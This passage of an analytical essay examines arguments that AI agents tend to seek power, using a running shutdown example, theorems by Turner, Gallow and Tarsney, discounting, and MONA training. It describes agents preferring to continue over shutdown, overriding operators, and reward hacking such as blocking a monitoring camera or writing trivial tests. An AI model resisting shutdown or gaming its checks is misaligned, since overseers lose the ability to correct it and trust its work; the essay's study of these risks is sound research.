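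Gallow proves that such an agent is as likely to prefer any one course of action to another as the reverse. In the running example, it is as likely to prefer stopping to "continue, then issue a" as the other way round, and the same is true for b and c. The courses may still differ in how likely each is to be the best of all. He shows that with n courses, each has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of being best. In the example, stopping therefore has at least a 1/8 chance, and its chance is 1/4 if all four scores come from the same distribution.

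He then finds three biases. The first is towards **leaving less to chance**, which he proves for scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose the agent is at H, where a and b work reliably but c leads to C or to a new state, D, with equal chance. The value of issuing c is then the average of two scores, which tends to be closer to the middle than a single score. So c is less often the best choice and also less often the worst. The chance of being best is about 35% for a, 35% for b and 30% for c.

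The second is towards **keeping its desires**. Suppose that at H the agent can rewrite its preferences so that it will always issue *a*. If it cares only about where it ends up, rewriting does no harm when A is its favorite outcome, but makes things worse in the two thirds of cases when A isn't. If it may also care whether it has rewritten itself, there are four outcomes to compare: A, B or C with its old preferences, and A with the new ones. It then does best to keep its preferences three quarters of the time. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Ward, Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to protect their goals.

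The third bias is towards **having more choices later**. Gallow imagines an agent that can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. The game ends when it takes a prize. Only one of its many possible plans takes the first prize, so an agent that commits to a whole plan at the start will probably wait. An agent that decides each day will probably wait too, because it compares today's prize with the best of all the later ones.

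This last bias is the closest to power-seeking, but it isn't a bias towards survival. In another of his examples, the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The bias favors playing because there are more choices afterward. To adapt the running example, suppose S is a dock where the agent stays safely switched on, while continuing destroys the agent one time in six and otherwise takes it to H. If each outcome's score, including the score for being destroyed, is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent continues with probability 17/24, or about 71%.

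Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. If anything, he thinks the bias against leaving things to chance may count against becoming more intelligent, because an agent can't easily predict what it would do afterwards. He also warns that "more likely" can still mean unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

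Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, because for most items on Bostrom's list there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely to pursue them than not. This is a good objection to a claim about all decisions, but it leaves open whether random agents would usually gather resources in the decisions that AI systems will face. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to decisions.

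### A shared first step and similar outcomes

When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), one commenter argued that most random agents would gather technology and resources early and use the extra power later. Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes work against each other in such a case. More plans begin with a power-seeking step, but those plans tend to leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger.

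The commenter answered that we can infer little about the first step from even odds between two whole plans, because nearly all the best plans could begin by improving technology even if any plan is equally likely to beat or lose to any other. The running example has this structure, since stopping has even odds against each of the other three plans but is the best of the four only a quarter of the time. The commenter also proposed a test without either bias, set in a fully predictable world where the agent has the same number of actions whether or not it improves its technology, but each action has ten times the effect if it does.

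Whether an agent prefers a more powerful tool depends on how it scores the outcomes. Suppose a dial stands at 0. With its present tool the agent can leave the dial at −1, 0 or 1, and with a more powerful tool it can leave it at −10, 0 or 10. If its scores for the five positions are independent draws from one distribution, each tool is strictly better two fifths of the time, and in the remaining fifth the agent prefers 0 and can use either tool. But if the agent wants the dial as high as possible, or as low as possible, the more powerful tool is always better.

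So the case for resources depends heavily on Gallow's third assumption. Several commenters disputed it, because outcomes that share most of their features should usually get similar scores. Gallow replied that he had picked the most natural distribution he could find, partly out of charity to the thesis, and asked critics which one they would use instead. Another commenter answered that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that actual training procedures produce. We need that distribution to make a forecast, but no proof about random goals can supply it.

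### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney assumes less about how utility functions are drawn. His agents maximize expected utility over at least three final outcomes. He requires only that reshuffling the utilities among outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The utilities needn't be independent. He calls an agent random if its utility function is drawn this way and it chooses at random between tied options.

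He measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, and compares two positions in four ways:

| How the stronger position compares | What it offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and others | Is more likely to choose it than not |
| Interiority | All of those lotteries, plus small changes to each in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
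| Permuted inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers after we swap some outcomes, and others | Is at least as likely to choose it as not |
| Permuted interiority | All of those swapped lotteries, plus small changes to each in every direction | Is more likely to choose it than not |

Tarsney calls convergence weak if the probability is at least one half, strict if it is more than one half, and absolute if it is 1. Each guarantee holds for every distribution that meets his conditions.

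In the original running example, the options from continuing don't include the option from stopping, because the agent can't reach S from H. But if we swap S with A, the option from stopping becomes one of those available at H, so permuted inclusion holds. If we instead add a shutdown command at H, continuing offers everything that stopping does and more, so inclusion itself holds. A far-sighted agent for which no two final states have equal utility then strictly prefers to continue whenever S isn't its favorite, which is 3/4 of the time. In the remaining quarter, it is indifferent between stopping now and stopping later. Splitting those ties evenly gives a total probability of 7/8 that it continues.

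The extra 1/8 comes entirely from agents that have no reason to avoid shutdown and would give up nothing to continue. By contrast, an agent with the original utilities of 4 for A, 3 for S and 1 for C would accept up to a one-in-three risk of landing in C to reach H. To predict how hard an agent would resist shutdown, we need to separate agents like this one from those with no reason to avoid it.

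Interiority is a much stronger condition. Suppose stopping leaves the agent in one of the four states, each equally likely, while continuing lets it choose any of them. The agent can then do better by continuing unless it values all four states equally.

Tarsney applies this to survival. Destroying an agent leaves whatever lottery the world provides without it. If the agent could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then the set of lotteries available through survival includes the one that follows destruction, usually in its interior. Free information works similarly, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. He thinks money, energy and computing power fit the pattern less well, because to fit it they would have to help with every possible goal.

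This appears to contradict Gallow, who finds no bias towards survival, because the two analyses make different assumptions about what agents can care about. A survivor that does nothing gets the same result as a destroyed agent only if its utility function ignores its survival. Under Gallow's richer description, these are always different outcomes, so inclusion never holds and only the comparisons that swap outcomes remain.

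Those comparisons can give quite weak results. In one of Tarsney's examples, restated here with the states A, B and C, an agent chooses between two positions. The first offers a single lottery, with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for A, B and C respectively. The second offers a choice of two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second position offers more by permuted inclusion, but the agent is equally likely to choose either position, because it chooses the first whenever it prefers A to B and the second whenever it prefers B to A.

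### Positions that power can't rank

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict random agents in the way his four comparisons do. His proof uses two kinds of influence. With the four states of the running example, they look like this:

- **Veto:** the agent rules out one state and gets the other three with chances of 1/3 each.
- **Boost:** the agent picks one state and gets it with a chance of 1/2, and each of the others with a chance of 1/6.

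An easy-to-please agent, with utility 1 for three states and 0 for the fourth, prefers the veto (worth 1) to the boost (worth 5/6). A hard-to-please agent, with utility 1 for one state and 0 for the rest, prefers the boost (worth 1/2) to the veto (worth 1/3). With the original utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, both options are worth 3. Which option most agents in a population prefer therefore depends on whether most of them are easy or hard to please, even if every state is equally likely to be anyone's favorite.

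The POWER measure of Turner and colleagues gives every state a number, but only after we choose a distribution over reward functions. Tarsney's result means that this choice matters, because which of two positions is more powerful sometimes depends on whether the agents mainly want to avoid a few disasters or to obtain a few prizes.

His exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer can do better than that, so the ranking problem disappears. It nearly disappears for near-absolute power, because small changes in the available lotteries change their value only slightly.

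Even so, trying to gain such power may not be worth the risk. Suppose an agent faces an equal chance of each of the four states, for an average value of 2.5. If it tries to take control, it gets its favorite state (4) if it succeeds and its least favorite (1) if it fails. It should try if its chance of success is above 50%. If it could already expect 3.7 without trying, it would need a chance above 90%. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. He thinks it may reveal relatively little about systems in a world of many competing actors, where grabbing power is dangerous and prevents an agent from getting other things it might want.

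Power in Tarsney's sense doesn't always come at someone else's expense. If everyone at a table would accept any pizza topping that anyone suggested, each person has absolute power over the order. Tarsney expects conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he doesn't prove when it arises. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that a state can seek power without destroying all rival states, since it may care at least modestly about their people.

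### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad accepts the mathematics of the optimal-policy theorems but disputes what people infer from it. He calls his first objection **premise shifting**. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorems most naturally support a different claim, that a system already pursuing such an aim would resist being switched off. That is a good reply to someone who says we could always switch the system off, but it doesn't show that the system would have the aim.

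This is a fair criticism of the argument for catastrophe. It matters less if the claim is only that AI systems will tend to avoid shutdown, because the count includes harmless goals too. A system that refused to stop would be a problem for its operators even if its goal were harmless.

His second objection is about threat durability, meaning whether the danger would survive an easy fix such as Dreamland. Replacing S with five sleep modes raised the share of random goals that favor stopping to 5/8, and 97 modes would raise it to 97%. But if the agent values all the modes alike, the share stays at 1/4 however many the designers add. If the two cases are equally likely, then with five modes the probability of stopping is 7/16.

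The same doubt applies to the other branch. If A, B and C are parking spaces and the agent doesn't care which one it gets, it is effectively choosing between two outcomes, and the probability of continuing drops from 3/4 to 1/2. Tarsney's framework has the same problem, because under permuted inclusion, five sleep modes give an agent more power than A, B and C do.

Defenders can reply that an agent free to act in the world can bring about outcomes that differ in ways that matter under almost any goal, whereas sleep modes differ only trivially. This is plausible and probably explains why Dreamland seems like a trick. But anyone who makes this reply is assuming that the agent cares about what happens in the outside world and not about its own internal states, and so is no longer reasoning from ignorance about its goals.

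**Motivational inertness** is the third objection, and the most important for forecasting. An agent acts on the values it has, so the values it would have after a reshuffle aren't direct evidence of what it will do. They become relevant only if it could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways of reshuffling those numbers, 18 make one of the crimes the best option, the same share that favors continuing in the running example. That doesn't mean he has a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to become one.

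His upbringing made some of these arrangements far more probable than others, and he expects training to do the same for a superintelligent system that can learn about morality. The comparison shows that counting the possible arrangements isn't enough to determine how probable each one is. Whether training works as well as a human upbringing has to be established separately.

### Whether designers can pick out the exceptions

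Defenders of the optimal-policy argument don't have to claim that goals are random. They can argue that designers have to hit one of the exceptional goals, and may miss. Thorstad discusses three reasons why they might:

- They may reward the wrong thing. Researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head instead of watering them.
- The system may learn a goal that fits its training but not new situations. An agent trained to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests.
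- They may be unable to detect a bad goal, because large systems are hard to interpret and a system with such a goal might have a reason to hide it.

He grants that errors like these will occur, but points out that the examples come from very simple systems and fall far short of a willingness to disempower humanity. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. GPT-4o answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that language models understand what people mean by such an instruction, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do when pursuing a goal of its own, because a system can understand a moral reason without acting on it.

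How much the count matters depends on how often training fails to produce the ranking the designers want, and on which rankings it produces instead. Suppose they want the agent to rank S first, and training succeeds 90% of the time. If a failure produces a random ranking, the agent continues with probability 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5%. If every failure moves S down to second place, the probability is 10%. If failures only change the order of A, B and C, it is zero. The count affects only the first result, and even there the failure rate matters more.

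Designers may also have an easier target than a full ranking. According to the essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the motivations that matter most are those that make a system reject opportunities to go rogue, and a system could have them without wanting the same long-term future as humans. In the running example, suppose the operator has told the agent to stop, and overriding the instruction lowers its utility by 2 units. Of the 24 ways of assigning the four utilities, stopping is now better in 12, continuing is better in 6, and the two are tied in 6. If the penalty is more than 3 units, stopping is better in all 24. The designers would then not need to control how the agent ranks the four states, but they would need to keep the penalty larger than anything the agent could gain by overriding the instruction.

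Tarsney notes that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. Suppose overriding the operator is equally likely to subtract 2 units or add 2. Splitting ties as before, the agent continues with probability 11/16, or about 69%, not much less than 75%. But designers have reason to train only for the aversion, so even odds would be a strange estimate for a real system. We could get a better estimate by testing how reliably their training produces the aversion, including in situations where the system has much more to gain by overriding than it had in training.

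## Checking how far ahead the agent looks

An agent willing to override its operator may still have no reason to seek power if the benefits would arrive later than anything it cares about. Both arguments therefore need an assumption about how far ahead the agent looks. The optimal-policy theorems include this assumption as a discount rate, but the coherence argument usually leaves it out.

### What coherence says about time

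Suppose the agent in the running example cares only about its state one step from now. With the original rewards of 3 for S and 0 for H, it stops, even though A is worth 4. Its preferences over next-step states are complete and transitive, and if it ranks lotteries by expected next-step reward, they also satisfy independence and continuity. An agent can therefore be coherent and still look only one step ahead.

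Coherence does constrain how an agent's preferences about the future change as time passes. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but who 30 days later would rather have $100 that day than $110 the next. A trader could charge such a person a coin to swap the $100 for the $110, and another coin a month later to swap back. As with other money pumps, someone who foresaw the reversal could plan ahead to avoid the loss.

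Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent avoids such reversals in every environment if and only if the weights it later puts on future rewards are proportional to the weights it gave those rewards at the start. Discounting by a constant γ between 0 and 1 meets this condition, whether γ is 0.01 or 0.99. So does a fixed lifetime, in which rewards count fully until a known date and then not at all.

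A horizon that moves forward with the agent fails because it can make the agent put off a reward forever. In one example, a prize is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, and the agent can take it only once. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one always prefers to wait another step, so it never takes the prize. An agent that instead discounts future rewards takes it at the third step with γ = 0.9 and at the first with γ = 0.5.

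Avoiding needless losses thus favors a steady discount rate, but not a high one. The agent with γ = 0 is a borderline case. It makes no plans that it could later reverse, because it is indifferent to everything after the next step, but it will care about those later steps when it reaches them.

### Discounting, planning depth and episodes

People call an agent myopic for several reasons, and not all of them make it less likely to seek power. A low discount factor, γ, is part of what the agent wants. It gives rewards gradually less weight the later they arrive, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away still counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value.

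**A fixed planning depth** limits what an agent can work out, but the agent may still care about the distant future. In a comment on *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner (posting as TurnTrout, 2019) explained that his theorems concern discounting, and agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead.

Suppose the agent wants the highest long-run average reward but can see only one step ahead. It knows that S has a reward of 0.6 and that H leads to three permanent states, each equally likely to have any reward from 0 to 1. The best of three such rewards averages 0.75, so the agent goes to H. If H led to only one permanent state, the agent would expect 0.5 and stop at S. Because the agent can't see what the options are worth, it chooses based on how many there are, so a short planning depth doesn't by itself prevent power-seeking.

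Confining reward to an episode is a feature of training. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes the unit that developers call an episode, such as one game of chess, from the incentivized episode, which is the period after an action within which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring that action's consequences. If training lasts from January to July, this period can't exceed six months, and it may be much shorter.

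A system can learn a goal that extends beyond the period over which training rewards it. If developers reward a system for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, it might learn to want coins within those ten minutes or coins over all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has never selected for consequences a trillion years away, though some people care about them. We can therefore infer from the length of an episode how far ahead training directly pushes a system to look, but we need other evidence about how far ahead it actually looks.

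### Losses across episodes

An agent can be coherent within each episode and still do badly over many episodes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, each day's agent can take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Over ten days, always taking earns a total of 10, while always giving earns 90, because every agent except the first receives 10.

An agent that cares only about the current day takes the 1 unit every time, which adds up to a loss of 80 over all the days. But it never chooses an option that it values less, because it puts no value on tomorrow's reward and can't change what happened yesterday. The loss therefore gives it no reason to adopt a longer-term goal, and training won't produce one unless something in the training process responds to rewards across days.

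Some training processes do respond this way, even when their designers intend otherwise. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) tested learning algorithms that were supposed to ignore the future, using a similar game, a prisoner's dilemma against one's past self. Carlsmith reports that simple policy-gradient agents, which adjust their behavior directly towards whatever earned more reward, learned to take the immediate reward. However, some agents trained with Q-learning cooperated almost 90% of the time.

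Q-learning keeps an estimate of the reward that follows each action. An agent that usually gives will usually find that its predecessor gave too, so the estimate for giving can stay high even though taking would earn more on any particular day. Krueger and colleagues also found that selecting among a population of agents could favor cooperation. Developers who want an agent to ignore later episodes should therefore test whether it does, rather than rely on how they labeled the episodes.

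### How the horizon changes the running example

We can calculate how strongly discounting affects the tendency to continue. Suppose the rewards for S, H, A, B and C are independent, uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1, and let M be the largest of the rewards for A, B and C. Multiplying the discounted totals by (1 − γ)/γ, and leaving out the starting state because both choices share it, gives a weighted average reward for each choice:

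```
stop:      R(S)
continue:  (1 − γ) × R(H) + γ × M
```

Continuing is better when the second number is larger. The chance that R(S) falls below any given number between 0 and 1 is that number, so the probability that continuing is optimal is the average of the second number. R(H) averages 1/2 and M averages 3/4, so this probability is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or **1/2 + γ/4**.

Suppose the agent must pass through k intermediate states, each with its own random reward, before it can choose among A, B and C. In the original example k is 1, because H is the only intermediate state. The weight on M becomes γ^k, and the rest falls on states the agent can't choose between, so the probability is 1/2 + γ^k/4.

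| Discount rate | One intermediate state | Ten intermediate states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50.02% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 58.7% |
| 1 (average reward) | 75% | 75% |

How high the discount rate must be to produce a strong tendency depends on the environment. At γ = 0.99, the probability is 72.6% with ten intermediate states but only 59.2% with a hundred. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* makes the related point that, for every effective horizon, there is a task that requires a longer one to perform well.

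A fixed-length episode gives similar results to discounting when the choice comes early. If the agent adds up its rewards over n steps without discounting, and n is at least k, the probability is 3/4 − k/(4n). With one intermediate state, an episode of ten steps gives 72.5%, the same as γ = 0.9. With ten intermediate states, it gives 50%, because the episode ends before the agent reaches A, B or C, whereas at γ = 0.9 the rewards in A, B and C would still affect the agent's choice.

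At γ = 0, when the agent cares only about the next step, H still has more POWER than S (3/4 against 1/2). POWER measures what the agent could get once it is in a state, and from H the agent can pick the best of three rewards on its next step. From the starting state those rewards are two steps away, so the same agent ignores them and is as likely to stop as to continue. Continuing still seeks POWER by Turner and colleagues' definition, but that is no reason to predict that the agent will go to H.

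### When discounting reverses the count

The formulas average over many possible sets of rewards. The optimal-policy theorems make a stronger kind of claim, that in every orbit continuing is optimal at least as often as stopping. Discounting can make that claim false.

Take the rewards 0, −10, −100, −1,000 and −10,000, and assign them to S, H, A, B and C in all 120 possible orders. At γ = 0.5, H gets half the weight if the agent continues, so stopping is better whenever R(S) is greater than the average of R(H) and M. We can count the cases by looking at the reward for S:

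| Reward for S | Assignments that favor stopping | Assignments that favor continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 |
| −10 | 24 | 0 |
| −100 | 12 | 12 |
| −1,000 | 6 | 18 |
| −10,000 | 0 | 24 |
| **Total** | **66** | **54** |

Stopping is usually better because continuing forces the agent through H, which may be terrible. For example, when S has a reward of −10, the agent stops even if A has 0, because H then has −100 or worse and half of that outweighs the benefit of A. If we remove the minus signs, so that the rewards range from 0 to 10,000, continuing is better in 96 of the 120 assignments. The result depends on whether the agent mainly wants to avoid disasters or obtain prizes, as with Tarsney's veto and boost.

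The theorems also reshuffle the reward of the starting state. If we do the same and add a sixth reward of −100,000, stopping is the best choice in 396 of 720 assignments, which is the same 55%.

The two branches don't meet the condition that they match step by step. An agent that continues spends a step in H first, so no exchange of states can make the two visit distributions match when γ is below 1.

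The proof's swap can fail. Suppose S has a reward of −10, H has −1,000 and A has 0. Stopping is worth −10 and continuing is worth −500, so the agent stops. Swapping the rewards of S and A should make continuing the better choice, but H still has −1,000, so the agent still stops.

Adding the waiting state W before S restores the match. At γ = 0.5, stopping is optimal in only 264 of the 720 ways to assign the six rewards, from 0 to −100,000, to S, W, H, A, B and C.

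A higher discount rate also helps, but no rate below 1 is high enough for every set of rewards. With the original five rewards, stopping wins in 66 of the 120 assignments at every γ between 0.1 and 0.9. Continuing wins in a majority above 0.9, but reaches its long-run share of 90 only above 0.999. If each negative reward is a thousand times the previous one instead of ten times, stopping still wins in 66 assignments at γ = 0.99.

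### Which results depend on the discount rate

The main results of Turner and colleagues differ in what they require:

| Result | What it compares | Discount rate | Covers the running example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | POWER of two states | Every γ | No |
| Proposition 6.9 | Two actions | Every γ | Only with W added |
| Proposition 6.12 | POWER of two states | γ = 1 | Yes |
| Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 | Where the agent ends up | Average reward | Yes |

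Turner's forum post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* explains that the split arises because the paths to the permanent states no longer have to match at γ = 1. Someone who applies the shutdown result to an agent that discounts has to argue that its discount rate is close enough to 1 for the rewards in question.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with the discount rate γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave it to future work to connect their average-reward results about optimal actions with discount rates just below 1.

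The optimal-policy theorems limit how much a reversible move can change POWER to (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. This limit is half the range at γ = 0.5 and the whole range at γ = 0. An impatient agent benefits only from options that are close by. For example, if the agent could step back from H to the starting state and rewards were random between 0 and 1, H would have POWER of 4/5 at γ = 0 and the starting state would have 2/3, but the two would be equal at γ = 1.

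None of this lets us infer an agent's discount rate from its behavior. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any reward function and any γ between 0 and 1, we can construct another reward function that has the same optimal policies at a different discount rate in that range. With the original rewards, the agent continues at γ = 0.9 and stops at γ = 0.5. If we change the rewards to 20 for A, 15 for S, 10 for B, 5 for C, 16 for H and 14.4 for the starting state, the agent continues at γ = 0.5 too, because continuing is worth 18 and stopping is worth 15, not counting the starting state's reward.

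This result depends on the reward of 16 for H, which makes H attractive in itself. So a steep discount rate is reassuring only if we also know that the reward function gives the agent no immediate reward for gaining power.

### Power that pays off within a short horizon

Developers may have good reasons to reward an agent immediately for steps that will be useful later. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method proposed by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), does this while keeping the agent itself short-sighted. The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, which is equivalent to γ = 0, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

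In the running example, an overseer who correctly judged the long-run value of each state at γ = 0.9 would score H at 36 and S at 30, so the agent would continue. An overseer who wanted the agent to stop could score H lower. Because the agent's foresight comes from the overseer, the agent has no reason to take a step whose benefits only it can foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this in a causal model of training. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control those too. The MONA agent could still gain by manipulating the overseer within the current step, for example by persuading a human rater that a harmful action will turn out well.

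The experiments compared MONA with ordinary training in small environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In another, agents moved blocks in a grid world while a camera monitored them, and under ordinary training they learned to block the camera and score twice.

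This is good evidence that removing an incentive to plan ahead can prevent a two-stage trick, although a two-step language-model environment is far from a long real-world task. The protection also depends on how the overseer forms the estimate, because multi-step tricks could return when approval depended on the actual outcomes of the agent's actions. Farquhar and colleagues say their method removes the training incentive for such tricks but doesn't guarantee that a model has no other reason to use them.

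An agent can also gain from seeking power within a short horizon without any approval, if it can get power quickly enough. With the original rewards and no discounting within an episode of n steps, an agent that passes through k intermediate states with zero reward gains from continuing if 4(n − k) > 3n, or n > 4k. If H is the only intermediate state, five steps are enough. With ten intermediate states, the episode must last at least 41 steps.

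The length of a step matters too. In MONA, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could take into account. Suppose the agent can submit "continue, then issue a" as one action, and receives its reward only at the end. It can then reach S, A, B or C in one step, so k is 0. With random rewards, even an agent with γ = 0 then avoids S three quarters of the time. If one step covers a week of independent work, an agent that looks only one step ahead can benefit from anything it gains during that week. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that very long or consequential steps are also hard to evaluate.

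A drawback of shorter horizons is that a MONA agent won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues propose the method as preparation for much more capable systems. They don't recommend it for current ones, because they consider today's risks limited.

A system might also become short-sighted without its developers intending it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes agents that seek a high return on each action, and suggests they might be less likely to take over than agents that seek reward over a whole episode. The two kinds behave the same way in typical cases, so developers would need to tell them apart with tests in which an agent has to give up reward on one action to gain more later in the episode.

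## Checking agents that do not optimize perfectly

Real agents, even those that plan far ahead, misjudge some options, overlook others, and settle for worse results than they could get. The coherence argument describes an agent that no trader can exploit, and the optimal-policy theorems describe one that always picks the best policy available. To apply either argument to a real system, we need to know how much of it still holds when the agent falls short of these ideals.

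### Exploitable agents and the pressure to change

All real agents can probably be exploited in some situations. Grace notes that people still make the inconsistent choices of the Allais paradox, even though humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent.

An exploitable agent may still be unwilling to shut down, however. Suppose the agent in the running example prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to S. A trader can take its coins with a money pump, but the agent still continues, because it prefers every state beyond H to S. So learning that an AI system is incoherent gives us little evidence about whether it will seek power, unless the incoherence affects how it compares shutdown with the alternatives.

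Grace argues that agents with such flaws are under pressure to become more coherent. She accepts Shah's point that any behavior fits some utility function, but replies that forecasts are about probabilities, and coherence can make a behavior less likely without ruling it out. She adds that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, and that an observer doesn't discover those by inventing a utility function to fit its behavior.

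Her example is an assistant bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. If the bot wants its owner to have money and a good membership, but weighs these aims differently in different comparisons, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change. An observer could also explain the bot's choices by saying that it likes agreeing to things.

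Grace expects such changes to remove the conflict and leave most of the agent's preferences unchanged. If a creature treats a red ball as worth anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls, it will more likely settle on 12 than start wanting a peculiar sequence of trades. It will then waste less and so pursue its aims more effectively. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that keeps rotating through three chief executives with different plans.

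In the running example, suppose the agent will pay between half a coin and one and a half coins to move from S to A, depending on how the trader words the offer. If it settles on one coin, it will pursue A more consistently. In the same way, an agent that prefers S to A and is equally inconsistent about the price will pursue S more consistently once it settles on one price. The pressure Grace describes makes agents better at getting what they already roughly want, so it leads to power-seeking only if power would serve the aims they started with.

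The pressure may also be weak. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page written mainly by Grace, lists what has to be true before the risk of exploitation changes an agent from within:

- The agent can detect the flaw, which may be hard if the flaw is a relation among many preferences that it can't inspect directly.
- The realistic risk of loss is large enough for the agent to make fixing the flaw a priority.
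- The agent treats the loss as a reason to change. It might instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since it approved of every trade.
- The agent is able to alter its own preferences.

Developers could make the change instead, but they would mainly want the agent's preferences to match their own. The page concludes that the pressure exists but may often be too weak to matter. The pressure also doesn't apply to a system without preferences, because its choices can't frustrate any.

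### Other forms a capable mind might take

Another objection is that an agent might become more capable without becoming an expected-utility maximizer. The forum post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* uses "VNM-agent" for an agent that permanently maximizes one fixed utility function. Its author guesses that several simple patterns for a mind could be self-reinforcing, at least for a while.

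One possible example is an economy, which grows more capable over time without having a fixed utility function. Its behavior violates the independence axiom. Suppose some people care greatly about a possible flood and spend money preparing for it. If no flood comes, they have less money and influence than if nobody had expected one. What the economy produces when there is no flood therefore depends on how likely the flood seemed beforehand. The author isn't sure this example works, because an economy also has to protect itself from thieves and invaders, and nobody has shown in general how it could. The author warns that other stable kinds of mind might be just as deadly to humans.

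Byrnes replied that any smart mind must care about the future to some extent, which gives it a reason to seek power, though its other concerns may override that reason. He doubts that concern for the future would eventually displace all other concerns, because an agent that cares about being honest would not plan to stop caring about honesty.

Byrnes still concedes that, other things equal, agents that care only about the distant future will influence it most. Another commenter points out that such an agent might create successors with different concerns. For example, a mind that wants only to map one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who enjoy mathematics in general and don't need supervision.

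### Retargetability instead of optimality

The optimal-policy theorems extend to imperfect agents more precisely than the coherence argument does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, covers any decision procedure that takes a parameter and assigns a probability to each set of outcomes. The parameter could be a reward function or a number on a dial. The paper's results depend on retargetability, which means that changing the parameter can redirect the procedure from one set of outcomes to another.

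A procedure is **simply retargetable** from stopping to continuing if, whenever it is more likely to stop than to continue, the same reshuffle of the parameter makes it more likely to continue than to stop. For an optimal agent in the running example, exchanging the rewards of S and A has this effect. As with the earlier theorems, it follows that at least as many members of every orbit favor continuing as favor stopping.

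A procedure is **multiply retargetable**, with some number n, if n different reshuffles meet these conditions:

1. Each reshuffle turns every setting that favors stopping into one that favors continuing.
2. The resulting settings are ones the procedure can actually have.
3. Two different reshuffles never produce the same setting, even if they start from different ones.

Under these conditions, **Theorem 3.6** states that in every orbit, at least n times as many members favor continuing as favor stopping. To see why, suppose k settings in an orbit favor stopping. Each of the n reshuffles turns them into k distinct settings, because a reshuffle can always be undone. These all favor continuing, by the first condition, and the n groups don't overlap, by the third. So at least n × k settings favor continuing. For the optimal agent, k is 6 and n is 3, which gives the 18 reward functions already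 counted.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the result holds for any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the outcomes, even if it chooses badly. For example, an agent that always picks the worst outcome still continues for 18 of the 24 reward functions, because S is the worst state in only six of them.

The main exception is a procedure with a built-in preference that the parameter can't change. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a "stubborn" procedure that picks the same option at every setting.

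### Three bounded agents

We can check what the theorem covers by replacing the optimal agent in the running example with three imperfect ones. All three are far-sighted, so the delay at H doesn't matter to them. Every way of assigning a given set of rewards to S, A, B and C is equally likely.

An agent that knows whether stopping or continuing is better may still choose the worse option 20% of the time. Continuing is better for three quarters of the assignments, so this agent continues with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

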